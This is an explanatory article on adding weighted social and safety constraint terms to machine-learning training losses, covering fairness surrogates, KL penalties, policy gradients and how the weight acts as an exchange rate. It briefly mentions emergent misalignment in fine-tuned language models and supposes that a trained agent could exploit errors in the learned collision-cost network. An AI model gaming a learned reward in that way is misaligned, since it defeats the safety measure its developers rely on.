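# Adding weighted social and safety constraints to a training loss

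## What does it mean to add a constraint to a training loss?

Most machine-learning models learn by lowering one number, which measures how badly they do their main task. The people who build them usually care about other things too. For example, they may want a lending model to treat men and women alike, or a chatbot to refuse to help with a poisoning. A common approach is to express the extra demand as a second number, multiply it by a weight, add it to the first, and train the model to lower the sum. Engineers do this with classifiers, language models, and agents that learn by trial and error, and it often takes little more than one extra line of code. The meaning of the weight is less obvious, and much of the research on the subject tries to explain it.

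### Gradient descent

A model's parameters, written together as θ, are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes them to lower the task loss, L(θ), which measures how poorly the model does its main job. For a classifier, L(θ) might be the average penalty for wrong predictions over the training examples.

The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope gives how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly. Taken together the slopes point in the direction of steepest increase, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats that step many times:

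θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The arrow means "replace the value on the left with the value on the right". The learning rate, η, is a small positive number that sets how far each step goes.

### The second gradient

Now take a constraint term, C(θ): a differentiable number (one that has a gradient) that is larger the further the model is from a social or safety requirement. The weight, λ, is a non-negative number that multiplies it. The update becomes

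θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λ∇C(θ))

Current systems use the rule in exactly this form. One example is *LWGR* (2026), a method for training recommender systems, in which the constraint term is meant to stop the new recommender from becoming worse than an earlier reference model.

The rule seems to steer the model with two separate forces. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed weight (one set before training and not adjusted in response to violations), it is ordinary training on a different loss. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, and multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its slope by the same constant, so

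∇(L + λC) = ∇L + λ∇C

Every step is therefore identical to a step of gradient descent on L + λC. *An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints* (Song and Lee, 2024) presents the summed loss, then the weighted gradients, and places most earlier methods under this scheme. So anyone who weights the gradients with a fixed λ has chosen L + λC as the objective, even if they never wrote it down.

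Song and Lee put a weight on each of the two terms. Only the ratio of these weights affects where the minimum lies, since multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. Some papers therefore make the weights add up to one. In *Counterfactual fairness* (2020), for example, the loss is (1 − λ) times the original loss plus λ times a fairness penalty. A weight of 0.5 in that notation corresponds to λ = 1 in the notation used above, and a weight of two thirds corresponds to λ = 2. Weights from different papers need to be converted to the same notation before they can be compared.

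The equivalence fails once a method processes the gradients further. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, adapts a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of outputs and scores each one relative to the rest. One version adds up each output's reward and weighted costs, then divides by the standard deviation of those sums across the group. Because the divisor depends on the weights, raising the weight on one cost also rescales the influence of the reward and of every other cost, and doubling all the weights at once changes nothing. Methods that alter one gradient when it opposes the other (gradient conflict) break the equivalence in a different way.

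### A one-parameter example

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the main task is best served by θ = 3, and the constraint is best served by θ = 0:

L(θ) = (θ − 3)²  and  C(θ) = θ²

The gradient of the task loss is 2(θ − 3), and the gradient of the constraint is 2θ. Training starts at θ = 3, where the task loss is zero, with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The task gradient is 0 and the constraint gradient is 6, so the first step moves θ to 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.4. At 2.4, the task gradient is −1.2 and the constraint gradient is 4.8. They sum to 3.6, so the second step moves θ to 2.04. The third moves it to 1.824. The steps keep shrinking as θ approaches 1.5, where the gradients are −3 and 3 and cancel out.

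In general the movement stops where 2(θ − 3) + 2λθ = 0, which gives

θ = 3/(1 + λ)

| Weight λ | Minimiser θ | Task loss L | Constraint term C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

When λ is positive, neither gradient is zero at the resting point. Any further improvement in one term there worsens the other by the same amount, after weighting. The pairs of L and C in the table all lie on the trade-off curve, the set of pairs at which neither number can improve unless the other gets worse. Changing λ moves the model along this curve.

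### Preferences and requirements

The example doesn't specify how small C should be. If the developer just prefers a lower C, other things being equal, then C expresses a preference and λ is the exchange rate between C and task loss. With λ = 2, a change to the model is an improvement if it raises task loss by less than two units for each unit of C it removes.

A requirement takes the form C(θ) ≤ ε, where the constraint level ε is the largest value of C that the requirement allows. A model that meets the requirement is feasible. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) stress in *Position* that a model that violates a requirement is inadmissible however well it does the task, whereas under a preference a large enough gain on the task can make up for any violation.

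The weighted sum has no place for ε. One might try to put it in by penalising the excess over the level, C − ε, instead of C itself:

L + λ(C − ε) = L + λC − λε

The last term is a constant, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't affect the update. A run with ε = 1 therefore makes the same updates as one with ε = 5. The level ε can influence training only if something else depends on it, such as a multiplier, which is a weight that training raises when the constraint is violated and lowers when the constraint is met with a margin.

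In the example, a requirement of C ≤ 1 happens to match λ = 2. If the requirement were C ≤ 4, the best feasible model would be θ = 2, with a task loss of 1, but training with λ = 2 would still continue to θ = 1, with a task loss of 4. The same thing can happen to language models. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues) describes the usual last stage of training as maximising a weighted sum of rewards. Developers find the weights by trial and error, then check them against minimum requirements, for instance on harmlessness. The weighted sum, *L3Ms* points out, keeps penalising the model after its harmlessness score has passed the minimum, when a constraint would stop.

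There is a way to get ε into a fixed-weight loss, which is to build it into the constraint term. *From the possible to the optimal* (2026), on designing gene regulatory networks by gradient descent, does this with a penalty of

(max(0, Q − target)/target)²

where Q is the quantity to keep down. The penalty is zero whenever Q is within its limit and grows smoothly above it. Applied to the one-parameter example, with θ² as Q and a target of 1, this term with λ = 1 gives θ ≈ 1.29, at which θ² is about 1.66. With λ = 10 it gives about 1.09. So the level now does shape training, and the model no longer overshoots it, but at any finite weight the result still sits slightly on the wrong side. Ramirez and colleagues leave such penalties on violations out of their criticism, which they aim only at fixed sums of L and C.

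Part of that criticism concerns accountability. Raising ε visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering λ also relaxes it, but can look like routine tuning. A language model that was supposed to give no unsafe answers may then give a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, without anyone having stated that trade. This argument is based on the form of the problem rather than on experiments, and it seems right. But a developer who trains with a fixed weight can still write down ε separately and reject every model that fails to meet it. That would address much of the concern about accountability, though the developer would still have to search for a weight that works.

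Ramirez and colleagues also accept that many quantities are not requirements. Some are soft preferences, and others are rough proxies for which nobody could name a sensible threshold. A hard limit on these quantities would separate acceptable from unacceptable models more sharply than the problem supports.

### What the constraints are about

Equal treatment of groups is the oldest social constraint in this literature and still a common one. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) trains a retailer's pricing model to minimise a loss based on profit, plus a weighted term that encourages equal average prices for two groups of customers. Another component, with its own weight, trains an adversary to help make the price independent of group membership, which would be a stronger guarantee than equal averages. Adversarial training does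 not always converge, and a failure could put the retailer in breach of fairness rules, so the term for average prices is included partly as a safeguard.

Other constraints concern conduct, such as not insulting people or revealing private information. For language models, the most prominent is refusing harmful requests. Agents that act in the world may also have to keep some measure of harm low. For example, a robot's training might include a penalty for each collision.

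The mathematics is the same whatever the constraint is about. Song and Lee's constraints are mostly rules of logic and grammar, such as the rule that if one sentence entails a second, the second must not contradict the first. Their conclusions about how to combine two gradients may still be useful for fairness or safety, although a logical rule is much easier to state exactly than a social one.

The construction has many names, partly because so many fields use it. Ramirez and colleagues call it fixed weighted-sum penalisation. Work on fairness usually calls the added term a regulariser, a general word for anything added to a loss to discourage unwanted solutions. "Scalarisation" comes from the study of problems with several objectives and means combining them into one number. People who train one model on several tasks use the plainer term "loss weighting". In reinforcement learning, training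 raises a reward instead of lowering a loss, so the extra term is subtracted, and the literature on reward shaping deals with similar methods. Song and Lee use the term constraint injection, and call the weight "static" where others call it fixed. The software toolkit AIF360 lists one such method under "in-processing", because it acts during training rather than on the data beforehand or the predictions afterwards.

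### Where the idea came from

Adding a weighted penalty term to represent a constraint is older than machine learning. In *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*, a 1941 address published in 1943, Courant considered a membrane with an elastic force along its edge. He added to the membrane's energy a term that grows with the square of the edge's displacement, multiplied by a parameter. As the parameter increases without bound, the edge moves less, and in the limit it is clamped. On this view, a rigid constraint is an idealisation of a very strong restoring force. Gustafsson and Stenberg (2025), in *Finite element methods for elastic contact*, note that the lecture is widely regarded as the starting point of the penalty method in optimisation.

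Operations researchers turned the idea into general algorithms in the 1960s. In *The Sequential Unconstrained Minimization Technique for Nonlinear Programing, a Primal-Dual Method*, Fiacco and McCormick (1964) developed the theory behind C. W. Carroll's proposal to replace one constrained problem with a sequence of unconstrained ones. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* defines the quadratic penalty method as adding a multiple of the square of each constraint's violation to the objective. The classical method solves the resulting problem repeatedly, increasing the multiple each time. Training with a fixed weight also minimizes the sum of an objective and a penalty, but it solves a single problem instead of a sequence.

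Platt and Barr (1987), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, brought the question to neural networks, where quadratic penalties had recently become popular. They compared the penalty to a rubber band that pulls the network towards the constraint, and acknowledged that it is easy to use and allows compromises between constraints. However, no finite strength satisfies the constraint exactly. In the one-parameter example, where θ² is the quadratic penalty for the requirement θ = 0, a weight of 9 gives θ = 0.3 and a weight of 99 gives 0.03. Platt and Barr also found that with a small strength, the network reaches a good solution that breaks some of the constraints, while with a large one, it meets them quickly but then gets stuck in a poor solution. They therefore let the strengths change during the run, as multipliers.

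Researchers began adding fairness terms to training losses in the 2010s. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, started from an earlier analysis of census data in which about 30% of the men but only 11% of the women had a high income, a gap of 0.19. A simple classifier trained on the data widened the gap in its predictions to about 0.34. Deleting gender from the data reduced it only to 0.28, because other features carry much of the same information. Kamishima and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that grows with the statistical dependence between the prediction and gender. Its weight, η (not the learning rate here), lets the user trade accuracy against fairness. AIF360 includes the method with a default weight of 1.0, which doesn't indicate how large a gap will remain.

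Later work generalised the term. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) built a family of fairness regularisers for linear and logistic regression, ranging from fairness between groups to fairness between individuals, and varied the weight to trace the trade-off curve on six datasets. *fairret* (2023) defines a fairness regularisation term more broadly, as any non-negative number that quantifies a model's unfairness under a chosen statistic. Training minimises the task loss plus λ times that number. If the term is zero only for fair models, the weighted problem turns into the constrained one as λ goes to infinity, as in Courant's clamped membrane example.

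## How is a social or safety requirement given a gradient?

People usually state social and safety requirements as counts of yes-or-no events. For example, a lender must approve two groups at similar rates, or a chatbot may give a harmful answer to at most one request in a thousand. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) calls limits on such counts "rate constraints" and shows that a wide range of goals can be written this way. One example keeps a classifier's rate of positive predictions for men within ten percent of its rate for women. Another limits churn, the share of cases that a new model decides differently from the model it replaces.

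A count of this kind can't serve as the constraint term because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose predicted probability of repaying is above 0.5. If a small change to the parameters moves one applicant from 0.70 to 0.71, the lender still approves that applicant, so the approval rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. The rate changes only when someone crosses 0.5, and it jumps there, so its gradient is undefined. Adding λ times the count to the task loss would therefore leave gradient descent unchanged, whatever the value of λ.

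*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem for the "80% rule", a guideline supported by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The rule says that one group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 80% of the other's. If the decision boundary moves but everyone stays on the same side of it, the ratio of the two rates doesn't change, so its gradient is zero. Developers usually train on a surrogate instead, which is a differentiable quantity that replaces the requirement.

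### Four loan applicants

Take a lender with two groups of applicants, A and B. Its model computes a score from two inputs, years at the current address and income in tens of thousands:

s = 0.45 × years + 1.12 × income − 5.64

It then turns the score into a probability of repaying, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the lender approves anyone above 0.5.

| Applicant | Years | Income | Probability p | Decision |
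|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 5 | 0.9 | approve |
| A2 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | approve |
| B1 | 2 | 5 | 0.7 | approve |
| B2 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | refuse |

The approval rate is 100% in group A and 50% in group B. To get a gradient, replace each decision (1 or 0) with the probability behind it. The group means are then m_A = 0.75 and m_B = 0.45, and the constraint term can be their squared difference:

C = (m_A − m_B)² = 0.3² = 0.09

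The gradient follows from the chain rule. Raising one applicant's probability in group A raises m_A by 1/n_A as much, where n_A is the size of the group, so the slope of C with respect to that probability is 2(m_A − m_B)/n_A. In group B the slope has the opposite sign. The slope of p with respect to the score is p(1 − p), and the slope of the score with respect to the weight on an input is the value of that input, x. Putting these together, for the weight w on any input,

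∂C/∂w = 2(m_A − m_B) × [average of p(1 − p)x over A − average of p(1 − p)x over B]

The factor in front is 0.6. Before multiplying by x, the four applicants contribute 0.027, 0.072, −0.063 and −0.048. Multiplying each contribution by the applicant's years at the address and adding the results gives a slope of 0.345. The same calculation with income gives −0.108, and the slope for the constant in the score is −0.012. Gradient descent moves against these slopes, so it lowers the weight on years at the address, which differ between the groups, and slightly raises the weight on income, which does not.

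Using the constraint's gradient alone, one step with ηλ = 0.1 (the learning rate times the weight) changes the probabilities to 0.89, 0.56, 0.70 and 0.20, and C falls to about 0.077. None of the four decisions changes, but the surrogate still provides a direction for the update. A single step ten times as large gives 0.74, 0.21, 0.67 and 0.15, and C falls to about 0.004. The lender now approves one applicant in each group, but the rates are equal only because A2 has lost the loan. The squared difference falls equally whether group A does worse or group B does better, so any preference between the two must come from the task loss or another term.

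In practice, training estimates the group means from small batches, and noise in these estimates makes their squared difference too large on average, by the variance of the difference. If probabilities within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a batch holds eight people from each, the excess is 0.01, as much as a real gap of ten percentage points would add. Part of the gradient then pushes predictions within each group closer together. Larger batches reduce the problem. For a method that adjusts a model's outputs batch by batch, *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) recommends keeping each group's share the same in every batch, because otherwise gaps that are small within each batch can add up to a larger one overall.

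### When the surrogate is zero and the rates differ

Now suppose that both applicants in group A have a probability of 0.6, while those in group B have 0.9 and 0.3. Both means are 0.6, so C and its gradient are zero, yet the lender approves everyone in group A and only half of group B. C can also be positive when the approval rates are equal. With 0.9 and 0.8 in group A and 0.6 twice in group B, the lender approves all four, but C is 0.0625 and training continues to reduce it. Cotter and colleagues warn that a model trained on a relaxed constraint may violate the original one or be held to more than the original requires.

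The mismatch comes from the cut-off at 0.5. If the lender instead approved each applicant at random with probability p, the mean of p would be the expected approval rate, and the surrogate would measure the right quantity. Some requirements don't involve a cut-off. Troxell and colleagues note that when the output is a score or another continuous prediction, constraints on averages often match the intended requirement exactly. The pricing model described earlier, which had to charge two groups equal prices on average, is an example.

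When there is a cut-off, the developer can choose a curve that follows it more closely. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) compares several replacements for the step from 0 to 1, including a straight line, the S-shaped curve used above, and a smoothed version of the step. It also multiplies the score by a factor α before applying the curve. With α = 10, the original four probabilities become roughly 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 and 0.00, and the group means become 0.99 and 0.50, very close to the real approval rates.

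The steeper curve is more accurate, but its slope is about 0.15 at A2's score and below 0.003 for the other three applicants, so nearly all of the gradient now passes through one person. Making the curve steeper still would bring back the original problem. Khatti and colleagues found that such scaling didn't make training harder, and that larger factors improved their results. However, they imposed hard limits and used a more elaborate optimiser than gradient descent, so their findings may not apply to a fixed weight.

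They also prove a theorem that bounds the error: if every smoothed value lies within γ of 0 or 1, and the gap between the group means is at most ε, then the gap between the actual rates is at most ε + γ. This bound looks too low. In the case above where the surrogate is zero, ε is 0 and γ is 0.4, but the actual gap is 0.5. Each group's mean can be wrong by up to γ, and the two errors can be in opposite directions, which gives a limit of ε + 2γ. Either bound is useful only if the model leaves almost nobody near the cut-off.

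### Other ways to compare groups

Zafar and colleagues used the covariance between group membership and the score:

Cov = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) sᵢ

Here z is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, z̄ is its average, N is the number of people, and s is the signed distance from the decision boundary (the lender can use the score for s). Khatti and colleagues show that the covariance equals the difference between the groups' mean scores times a constant that depends only on the group sizes. For the four applicants, the mean scores are about 1.32 and −0.26 and the constant is ¼, so the covariance is about 0.39.

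The covariance is attractive mainly for its simplicity. When the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient of the covariance doesn't depend on the current weights. For the lender, this gradient is 0.875 for years and zero for income, because average income is the same in both groups. The covariance can be negative, so Zafar and colleagues set both an upper and a lower limit on it. They add that the same problem can be rewritten with the covariance in the training objective as a regulariser.

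Because scores have no upper limit, however, the covariance can easily reach zero without making the approval rates equal. Raising B1's score from 0.86 to about 4.01 would bring it to zero, but B1 already had a loan and B2 would still be refused, so the approval rates would remain 100% and 50%. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, attribute much of the trouble with such surrogates to people far from the boundary. They call the difference between the surrogate and the true disparity the surrogate-fairness gap, and find that it tends to be larger for surrogates without an upper limit.

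The gradient also depends on how the term treats the sign of the difference. *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (2017) penalises differences in the groups' average distance from the decision boundary, with one version for false positives and another for false negatives. Each version can use either the absolute value or the square of the difference. The absolute value is equally steep however small the difference is, and its slope is undefined at zero, while the slope of the square shrinks smoothly to zero as the difference does.

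If a penalty term keeps the sign of the disparity, minimizing it can push the model past equality. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) adds a penalty for each group, equal to the group's size times its unfairness times its own weight, so that developers can penalize some disparities more than others. Its main demonstration compares true positive rates, which are calculated only from people whose actual outcome was positive. When the weights are extremely large, the loss is lowest for a model that assigns probability 0 to everyone in one group and probability 1 to everyone in the others, which is an extreme disparity in the opposite direction.

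Instead of means, a developer can compare the whole distribution of predictions in each group. If the distributions are identical, the approval rates are equal at every cut-off. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, use

D(p, q) = −log[(∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²)]

where p and q are the two groups' distributions of predictions. The result is zero only when they coincide. In practice, the training code estimates the integrals by comparing every pair of predictions with a smooth similarity function. Applied to the case where both means were 0.6, with a bell-shaped similarity function of width 0.2, the estimate is about 1.57 instead of zero, so the disparity that the squared difference missed now has a gradient.

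Liu and colleagues divide fairness terms into three families. Some match predictions between groups, as above. Others penalise statistical dependence between the prediction and group membership, as in the method of Kamishima and colleagues, whose term is the mutual information

Σ P(ŷ, z) log[P(ŷ, z) / (P(ŷ)P(z))]

summed over predictions ŷ and groups z. It is zero when knowing someone's group tells you nothing about the prediction.

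The remaining family works on internal representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. If h is the representation of one person, a simple version is

C = ‖average of h over A − average of h over B‖²

Another penalty is the squared difference between the average representations h of groups A and B. Its gradient with respect to each h in group A is 2/n_A times the difference of the averages, where n_A is the number of examples in the group, and backpropagation carries this gradient back to the parameters. Maximum mean discrepancy, which Liu and colleagues list, compares the averages after transforming the representations, which can also capture other differences between the distributions. Penalizing differences in representations requires no decision or cut-off, but it is less directly connected to approval rates, because later layers can still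 treat two groups differently when their average representations are the same.

### Safe answers and reference models

Rates are awkward for language models, because a single answer consists of many words and someone has to judge whether it is harmful. One way round this is to collect answers that are known to be safe and train the model to make them likely. The constraint term is then cross-entropy, the same loss that language models ordinarily use:

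C = −(1/T) Σ log P(a_t | q, a_<t)

where q is the request, a_t is the t-th word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word) of the safe answer, a_<t is everything before it, and T is the length. If the model gives the next safe word a probability of 0.2, that word contributes about 1.61. The slope with respect to the word's score is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the update raises the score.

This term often has no explicit λ. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) mixes ordinary, well-behaved answers into a customer's fine-tuning data to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. If a share f of the sampled examples are safe ones, the average loss is (1 − f)L + fC, which is proportional to L + λC with λ = f/(1 − f). If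 a fifth of the examples are safe, λ = 0.25.

The choice of examples also shapes the gradient. Kaczér and colleagues ranked candidate examples by how much less likely the answer was under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model more likely to give incoherent answers to general questions, so they filtered out the refusals.

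If no good set of safe answers is available, the developer can try to preserve the behaviour of a model that is already safe. This is the purpose of the KL divergence to a reference model. For one next word, in one of its two directions, it is

KL = Σ p(v) log[p(v) / p₀(v)]

summed over every possible word v, with p from the model in training and p₀ from the reference model. Suppose only two continuations are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. The reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and after some fine-tuning the new model gives them 0.5 each. The divergence is then about 0.51. Its slope is −0.55 for the score of the refusal and +0.55 for the other, so the update restores some of the tendency to refuse.

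Kaczér and colleagues compute this term on the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning trains only a small set of add-on parameters, the reference predictions need little extra memory, because the code can compute them by running the same model with the add-on switched off. Using the term means assuming that the reference model is safe. The term penalises harmless changes as well as dangerous ones, which may make it harder to learn a task that requires new behaviour.

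Kaczér and colleagues also test a penalty on changes in internal representations:

C = ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h contains the new model's internal activations at every fifth layer and every position in the text, and h₀ contains the original model's. Both this term and the KL divergence have zero gradient at the start of fine-tuning, when the two models are identical, and affect training only once the new model differs from the original.

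### Learned costs

Sometimes nobody can write down a formula for the harm, but people can recognise it, or there are records of when it happened. A developer can then train a second model to predict the harm and use its output as the constraint term:

C = average of c_φ(x, y)

where x is the situation, y is what the main model did, and φ stands for the parameters of the cost model, which stay frozen. The cost model might learn from human ratings of answers, or from recordings of road users that ended in a collision or didn't.

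If y is a continuous quantity, such as a speed or a price, ∇C is the slope of the cost model with respect to y multiplied by the slope of y with respect to θ. This calculation doesn't work if y is a sampled sentence or a choice between braking and accelerating, because a small change in θ alters the probability of each choice, while the choice itself either stays the same or jumps to another.

### The route through rewards

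Reinforcement learning avoids this break, because it only needs the gradient of the probabilities. Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces behaviour y, let r(y) be the reward for the main task, and let c(y) be a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the expected value of r − λc:

J = Σ π(y)[r(y) − λc(y)]

Only π depends on θ, so the gradient is Σ ∇π(y)[r(y) − λc(y)]. Since ∇π = π∇log π, this can be written as an average over behaviour that the model itself generates:

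∇J = E[(r(y) − λc(y)) ∇log π(y)] = ∇E[r] − λ∇E[c]

This is the policy gradient. In the notation used so far, L is −E[r] and C is E[c], so maximizing J is the same as minimizing L + λC. The program doesn't have to differentiate the cost. It can let the model act, check whether a collision happened, and multiply the result by the gradient of the log-probability.

For example, suppose an agent at a crossing goes with probability p and otherwise waits. Going earns a reward of 1 and causes a collision one time in five. The slope of J with respect to the agent's score for going is p(1 − p)(1 − 0.2λ). With p = 0.5 and λ = 2, the slope is 0.15, so the agent learns to go more often. When λ is above 5, the slope is negative, so the agent learns to wait.

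The lender's surrogate is closely related to a policy gradient. If the lender drew each approval at random with probability p, a policy gradient on the approval rate would on average equal the gradient of the mean of p. The lender can compute that gradient with a simple formula, whereas the policy gradient method estimates it from samples.

Sampling works poorly when harms are rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts and each batch holds 1,000 answers, about 90% of batches contain no dangerous answer. Every sample in those batches has a cost of zero, so they provide no information about what to avoid. A learned cost model can help by giving near misses a value between 0 and 1, if its predictions are accurate.

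### Social norms at a crossing

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use both a learned cost and the route through rewards. They built a game in which one player controls a pedestrian, the other controls a vehicle, and both want to cross an intersection first. Players lose points for changing speed and earn 50 for crossing first. In a collision, the vehicle loses 100 points and the pedestrian loses 150. From 3,456 games between people, they concluded that players who coordinate well make the outcome predictable early, take complementary roles (one goes and the other yields), and respect whichever side has the advantage.

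In most of the study, Yang and colleagues put these principles into the instructions given to language models. In a separate experiment, they wrote them into the reward for two small reinforcement-learning agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. The first agent's reward covers only the task. It includes progress, the agent's own expected score, a penalty for accelerating or braking, and a penalty on the probability of a collision. The penalty for accelerating or braking is yes-or-no, so it has no gradient of its own. The collision probability comes from a network trained on the human games to predict which player will cross first or whether the players will crash.

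The second agent's reward contains the same ingredients plus

0.010 × ΔW/100 − 0.010 × max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.020 × |S − 90|/90

ΔW is the change in the two players' combined expected score. E is the uncertainty about the outcome accumulated so far, and it is penalized only above 5.27, the value that separates the best-coordinated human games from the rest. S is the sum of two angles, one for each player, that run from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. A sum near 90° means one player claims priority while the other gives way. If S is 75°, the last penalty is about 0.0033 per step, roughly the same as the penalty for one step of braking. There is no separate term for respecting the other side's advantage, although the expected scores include the unequal collision penalties.

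Yang and colleagues set all the coefficients by grid search, trying combinations of values on a validation set made up of 5% of the human data. The search changed some of the shared coefficients as well:

| Part of the reward | Task-only agent | Agent with norm terms |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Own expected score | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Switching between actions | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Predicted collision | 0.015 | 0.030 |
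| Combined expected score | none | 0.010 |
| Uncertainty about the outcome | none | 0.010 |
| Mismatched roles | none | 0.020 |

During training, the task-only agent's mean collision probability settled at around 0.15. With the norm terms, it fell to about 0.05. Elsewhere the paper defines this measure as the prediction network's estimate, so the figures are probably not counts of crashes. If so, the same network helped to set the agents' rewards and measure their safety, and an agent could in principle learn to exploit the network's errors.

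A tournament is somewhat reassuring on that point because it used the game's actual scores. Ten policies played one another, with 1,000 games for each pairing in each role. The agent with norm terms had both the highest individual score and the highest combined score. The task-only agent also had a fairly high individual score, but its combined score was notably lower. The opponents were all models, so the result doesn't establish how either agent would do against people.

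Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the norms. Another possible cause is that the second agent also has twice the penalty on predicted collisions and a smaller reward for progress, as the table shows. Both changes should make it more cautious. The researchers trained only these two agents, so measuring how much the norms contributed would require a third, with the second agent's coefficients for the shared terms and no norm terms.

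## What does the weight control, and when can no weight reach the target?

Yang and colleagues trained two agents for the crossing game, one with twice the weight on the penalty for predicted collisions. If training finds the exact minimum and the rest of the loss stays the same, raising the weight can't increase the constraint term, but it may not reduce it either. In some problems, every weight either leaves the requirement unmet or overshoots it by a wide margin.

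### Raising the weight

Take two weights, λ₁ < λ₂. Let θ₁ minimise the weighted sum under λ₁, and let θ₂ minimise it under λ₂. Each does at least as well as the other under its own weight, so

L(θ₁) + λ₁C(θ₁) ≤ L(θ₂) + λ₁C(θ₂)

L(θ₂) + λ₂C(θ₂) ≤ L(θ₁) + λ₂C(θ₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the task losses and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)C(θ₂) ≤ (λ₂ − λ₁)C(θ₁), so C(θ₂) ≤ C(θ₁). Putting this back into the top line gives L(θ₁) ≤ L(θ₂). A larger weight therefore never raises C or lowers L. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of either function, so it covers a large neural network as well as the one-parameter example.

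If the loss contains several constraint terms, the proof applies to one weight at a time, because the other terms can count as part of L. It gives no guarantee about those other terms. For example, raising the weight on collisions can make an agent ruder, even if the loss also penalises rudeness.

The result may not hold in real training, for two reasons. First, gradient descent usually stops somewhere other than the global minimum, and two runs that start from different random parameters may stop in different places. Second, the proof covers only C itself, measured on the training data, while developers tend to train on a surrogate for C and then check the model's decisions about people who were not in that data.

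### The weight as an exchange rate

In the one-parameter example, with L = (θ − 3)² and C = θ², the requirement C ≤ 1 matched a weight of 2. To see what the 2 means, let L*(ε) be the lowest task loss that any model can reach while keeping C ≤ ε. The best feasible parameter is √ε (for ε up to 9), so

L*(ε) = (3 − √ε)²

The slope of this function is −(3/√ε − 1), which is −2 at ε = 1. Relaxing the requirement slightly therefore lowers the task loss by two units for each unit of C, so moving the level from 1 to 1.01 lowers it by about 0.02. The matching weight, λ*, is this rate of decrease.

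The rate changes along the trade-off curve. At ε = 4 it is 0.5, and at ε = 9 it is zero, because the unconstrained model already meets the requirement. At ε = 0.01 it is 29, so the last small reductions in C raise the training loss steeply. Relaxing the level from 1 to 2 lowers the training loss by about 1.49 rather than 2, because the rate falls as ε increases.

The link between weight and rate holds beyond this example. Suppose training with weight λ reaches the exact minimum, where the constraint term is ε and the task loss is L₀. Every other model has a weighted sum at least as large, so every other model satisfies

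L ≥ L₀ − λ(C − ε)

If a model has C no larger than ε, the right-hand side is at least L₀, so its task loss can't be lower than L₀. The trained model therefore has the lowest task loss of any model whose C is no higher than its own. By the same inequality, relaxing the level by 0.1 could lower the task loss by at most 0.1λ. Where the trade-off curve is smooth, relaxing the level by a small amount lowers the task loss by almost exactly λ times that amount, so λ is the slope of the curve with its sign reversed.

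A developer usually needs the opposite result, because they choose the level first and then need a weight that produces it. Ramirez and colleagues prove that such a weight exists when L and C are both convex (bowl-shaped) and the best feasible model has a multiplier, a weight λ* that makes ∇L + λ*∇C = 0 at that model. The weighted sum is then also convex, so a model where its gradient is zero is a global minimum. If the task loss L is strictly convex (it has no straight stretches), that minimum is unique. Otherwise, the right weight may not determine a single model. For example, with L = 1 − θ and C = θ for θ between 0 and 1, a weight of 1 makes every value of θ equally good.

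### Why the same weight can be large or small

The weight is an exchange rate in units of L per unit of C, so its value depends on how L and C are measured. If a developer measures the gap between two groups in percentage points instead of fractions, C becomes 100 times larger and the matching weight 100 times smaller. Summing the task loss over 1,000 examples instead of averaging it makes the matching weight 1,000 times larger. Writing the same requirement in a different form can also change the weight. The requirements θ² ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ 1 are equivalent, but changing the constraint term from θ² to |θ| raises the matching weight from 2 to 4.

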